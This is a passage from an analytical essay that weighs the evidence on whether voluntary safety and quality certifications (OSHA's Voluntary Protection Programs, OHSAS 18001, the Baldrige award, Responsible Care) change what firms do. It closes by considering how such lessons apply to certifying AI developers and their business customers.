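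King and Lenox thought standards written outside an industry, such as the ISO 14000 series for environmental management, would make a useful comparison. OHSAS 18001 was one such standard for workplace safety. It required organisations to adopt certain procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a system for managing AI risks but does not set a limit on them.

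Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government data on injuries at individual American workplaces. Workplaces that became certified already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so part of their advantage came from safer workplaces being more likely to get certified. The researchers then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed. They estimated that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

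This is the best evidence here that a voluntary certificate can change what firms do, even when it covers procedures rather than results. It is not conclusive, because matching cannot account for hidden changes that coincided with certification, such as a new manager. A study of 5,147 Spanish firms found only a loose relationship between OHSAS 18001 certification and accident rates, and certification was more common in industries with worse safety records. Spanish firms may have applied the standard less seriously, but the studies also used different methods, so the 20 per cent figure may not apply elsewhere.

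### Workplaces that the government recognises

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the Voluntary Protection Programs for worksites with exemplary safety systems. Members are exempt from routine inspections, though OSHA still investigates deaths, serious injuries and complaints. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs* reports that in 2024 injury and illness rates at 1,006 member sites averaged 53 per cent below those of their industries. It also estimates that these sites "avoided" 3,605 injuries and illnesses.

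The estimate uses the industry average as its baseline, but a site normally needs a below-average injury rate to join. If a factory joins with half its industry's injury rate and has the same rate ten years later, OSHA's method still counts it as avoiding injuries every year.

A small site can also qualify through luck. If workplaces in an industry typically have three injuries a year for every 100 workers, an ordinary site with 50 workers would average 1.5. In about 56 per cent of years it would have one or none, so its injury rate would be below average even though it was no safer than a typical site. OSHA inspects a site's safety system before admitting it, which should exclude some lucky applicants, but by 2008 almost two-fifths of VPP sites had 100 workers or fewer.

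GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) criticised OSHA for never comparing VPP sites with similar sites outside the programme. OSHA had paid the polling company Gallup to evaluate the programme, but GAO judged the results unreliable because only 34 per cent of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody verified their answers.

The injury figures were also doubtful. GAO found that 35 per cent of the sampled sites with usable data had reported injury rates that differed from those OSHA staff recorded on visits. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's injury requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries.

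OSHA was slow to remove sites that no longer seemed exemplary. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 VPP sites, and OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review. One of the 17 had three separate fatal accidents. Another site kept the highest VPP status after inspectors investigating a death found seven serious violations.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 157 of 1,834 sites had above-average injury rates, and that inspectors had cited another 79 for serious, wilful or repeated violations. OSHA's rules allowed a site with a high injury rate to stay in the program for up to six years. OSHA replied that injury rates were only one of several measures it used, and that the vast majority of sites had exemplary safety systems.

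Most sites were in neither group, so VPP membership may still be a useful sign that a workplace is safer than average. But neither review measured whether joining made a site safer, and OSHA's 53 per cent figure cannot show whether it did.

### The Baldrige award and the ratio of 820 to 1

The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award recognises well-run American organisations. The Baldrige Foundation, which supports the award, cites an estimate that the government programme behind it produces benefits worth 820 times its costs.

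The ratio comes from *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program* (Link and Scott, 2011), which compared the programme's costs with the gains of the 273 organisations that had applied for the award since 2006. Link and Scott surveyed applicants about three kinds of benefit, which Quality Progress lists as cost savings, customer satisfaction and financial gains from more valuable sales. The estimate is based on answers from only 45 applicants. The journal version, *On the social value of quality* (Link and Scott, 2012), gives a range of 351 to 820 rather than a single ratio.

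Applicants that gained the most may have been more willing to reply. Suppose 45 organisations each report a gain of $10 million and the other 228 gained nothing. Applying the average reply to all 273 would give $2.73 billion, about six times the true total of $450 million. A sixth of 820 is still about 137, so this bias alone would not make the programme a bad investment.

It is harder to know what the applicants would have achieved otherwise. Link and Scott tried to account for this, but they relied on the applicants' own answers, and an organisation that had worked hard for a prize would probably have struggled to imagine doing without it. Some of the extra sales may also have come at competitors' expense, which would make them a gain for the applicant but not for the country. NIST, the federal agency that runs the programme, points out that the ratio counts all the costs but only the surveyed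 group's benefits, so it could also be too low.

The study supports only the modest claim that some applicants thought the award's criteria were worth far more to them than the programme cost. It did not measure whether anyone became safer. Better management also mainly benefits the organisation that adopts it.

### Audits, sanctions and published results

These schemes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a single feature. The closest to a direct comparison is between TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, because Edelman used the same tests on both. The results favour BBBOnLine, which checked applicants more carefully. The evidence for careful checking is less encouraging from Responsible Care after 2005, and OSHA's in-person visits to VPP sites did not keep out every poor performer.

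Sanctions may explain more of the difference. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the scholar Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. The institute twice gave its own findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But its members were also fewer and faced less competition than chemical companies, so sanctions may not have been the only reason for its success. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King concludes that effective programmes tend to be backed by pressure from government or campaign groups, and to have impartial checks on compliance and a way to revise their rules.

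A sanction also has to be quick enough to matter. OSHA could remove a site from VPP, but a company that can stay for six years with a high injury rate has little reason to lower it quickly. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they carelessly approve a bad applicant, and publishing the complaints they receive. Both ideas could apply to independent verification organizations.

Outsiders also need data that members do not control. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the law required companies inside and outside the programme to report their emissions. They note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. If a certifier publishes results only for its own members, nobody can tell whether they are improving faster than other companies.

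A certification standard should require more than firms already do. TRUSTe could have checked every site perfectly and still achieved little by enforcing rules that were already law. But a demanding standard may attract few applicants unless the reward is large.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Workplace safety is an easier case than frontier AI. Employers bear part of the cost of injuries, which the National Safety Council put at about $39,000 per incident in 2007, so better procedures can save them money. The chemical industry is a closer match, because most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. King and Lenox argue that Responsible Care protected the industry's shared reputation rather than the air and water, and a trade association can improve a reputation by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. AI developers similarly share a reputation.

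A pound of a toxic chemical is also the same quantity at every factory and in every year. AI has no equivalent measure of danger, and a developer may change its model many times before its next annual audit. King and Lenox had ten years of comparable data, and Viswanathan and colleagues had certification records covering more than two decades. A study of AI over a similar period would compare early and late products that barely resembled one another.

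There are also too few frontier developers for these methods. Suppose three of five developers are certified, and all three then improve more than the other two. This is the strongest evidence of an effect that ranking five developers could provide. Yet it would happen by chance one time in ten even if certification had no effect, because there are ten ways to choose three developers from five.

Researchers could learn more from the thousands of businesses that build products with these developers' models. If 400 banks wanted a certificate for their AI systems, a certifier could admit half of them this year, chosen by lottery, and the rest the next. It would test all 400 systems with the same attacks at the beginning and end of the first year, and publish both sets of results. This would show whether certification reduced common failures, such as leaks of customer data, but not whether certifying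 a frontier developer makes a catastrophe less likely.
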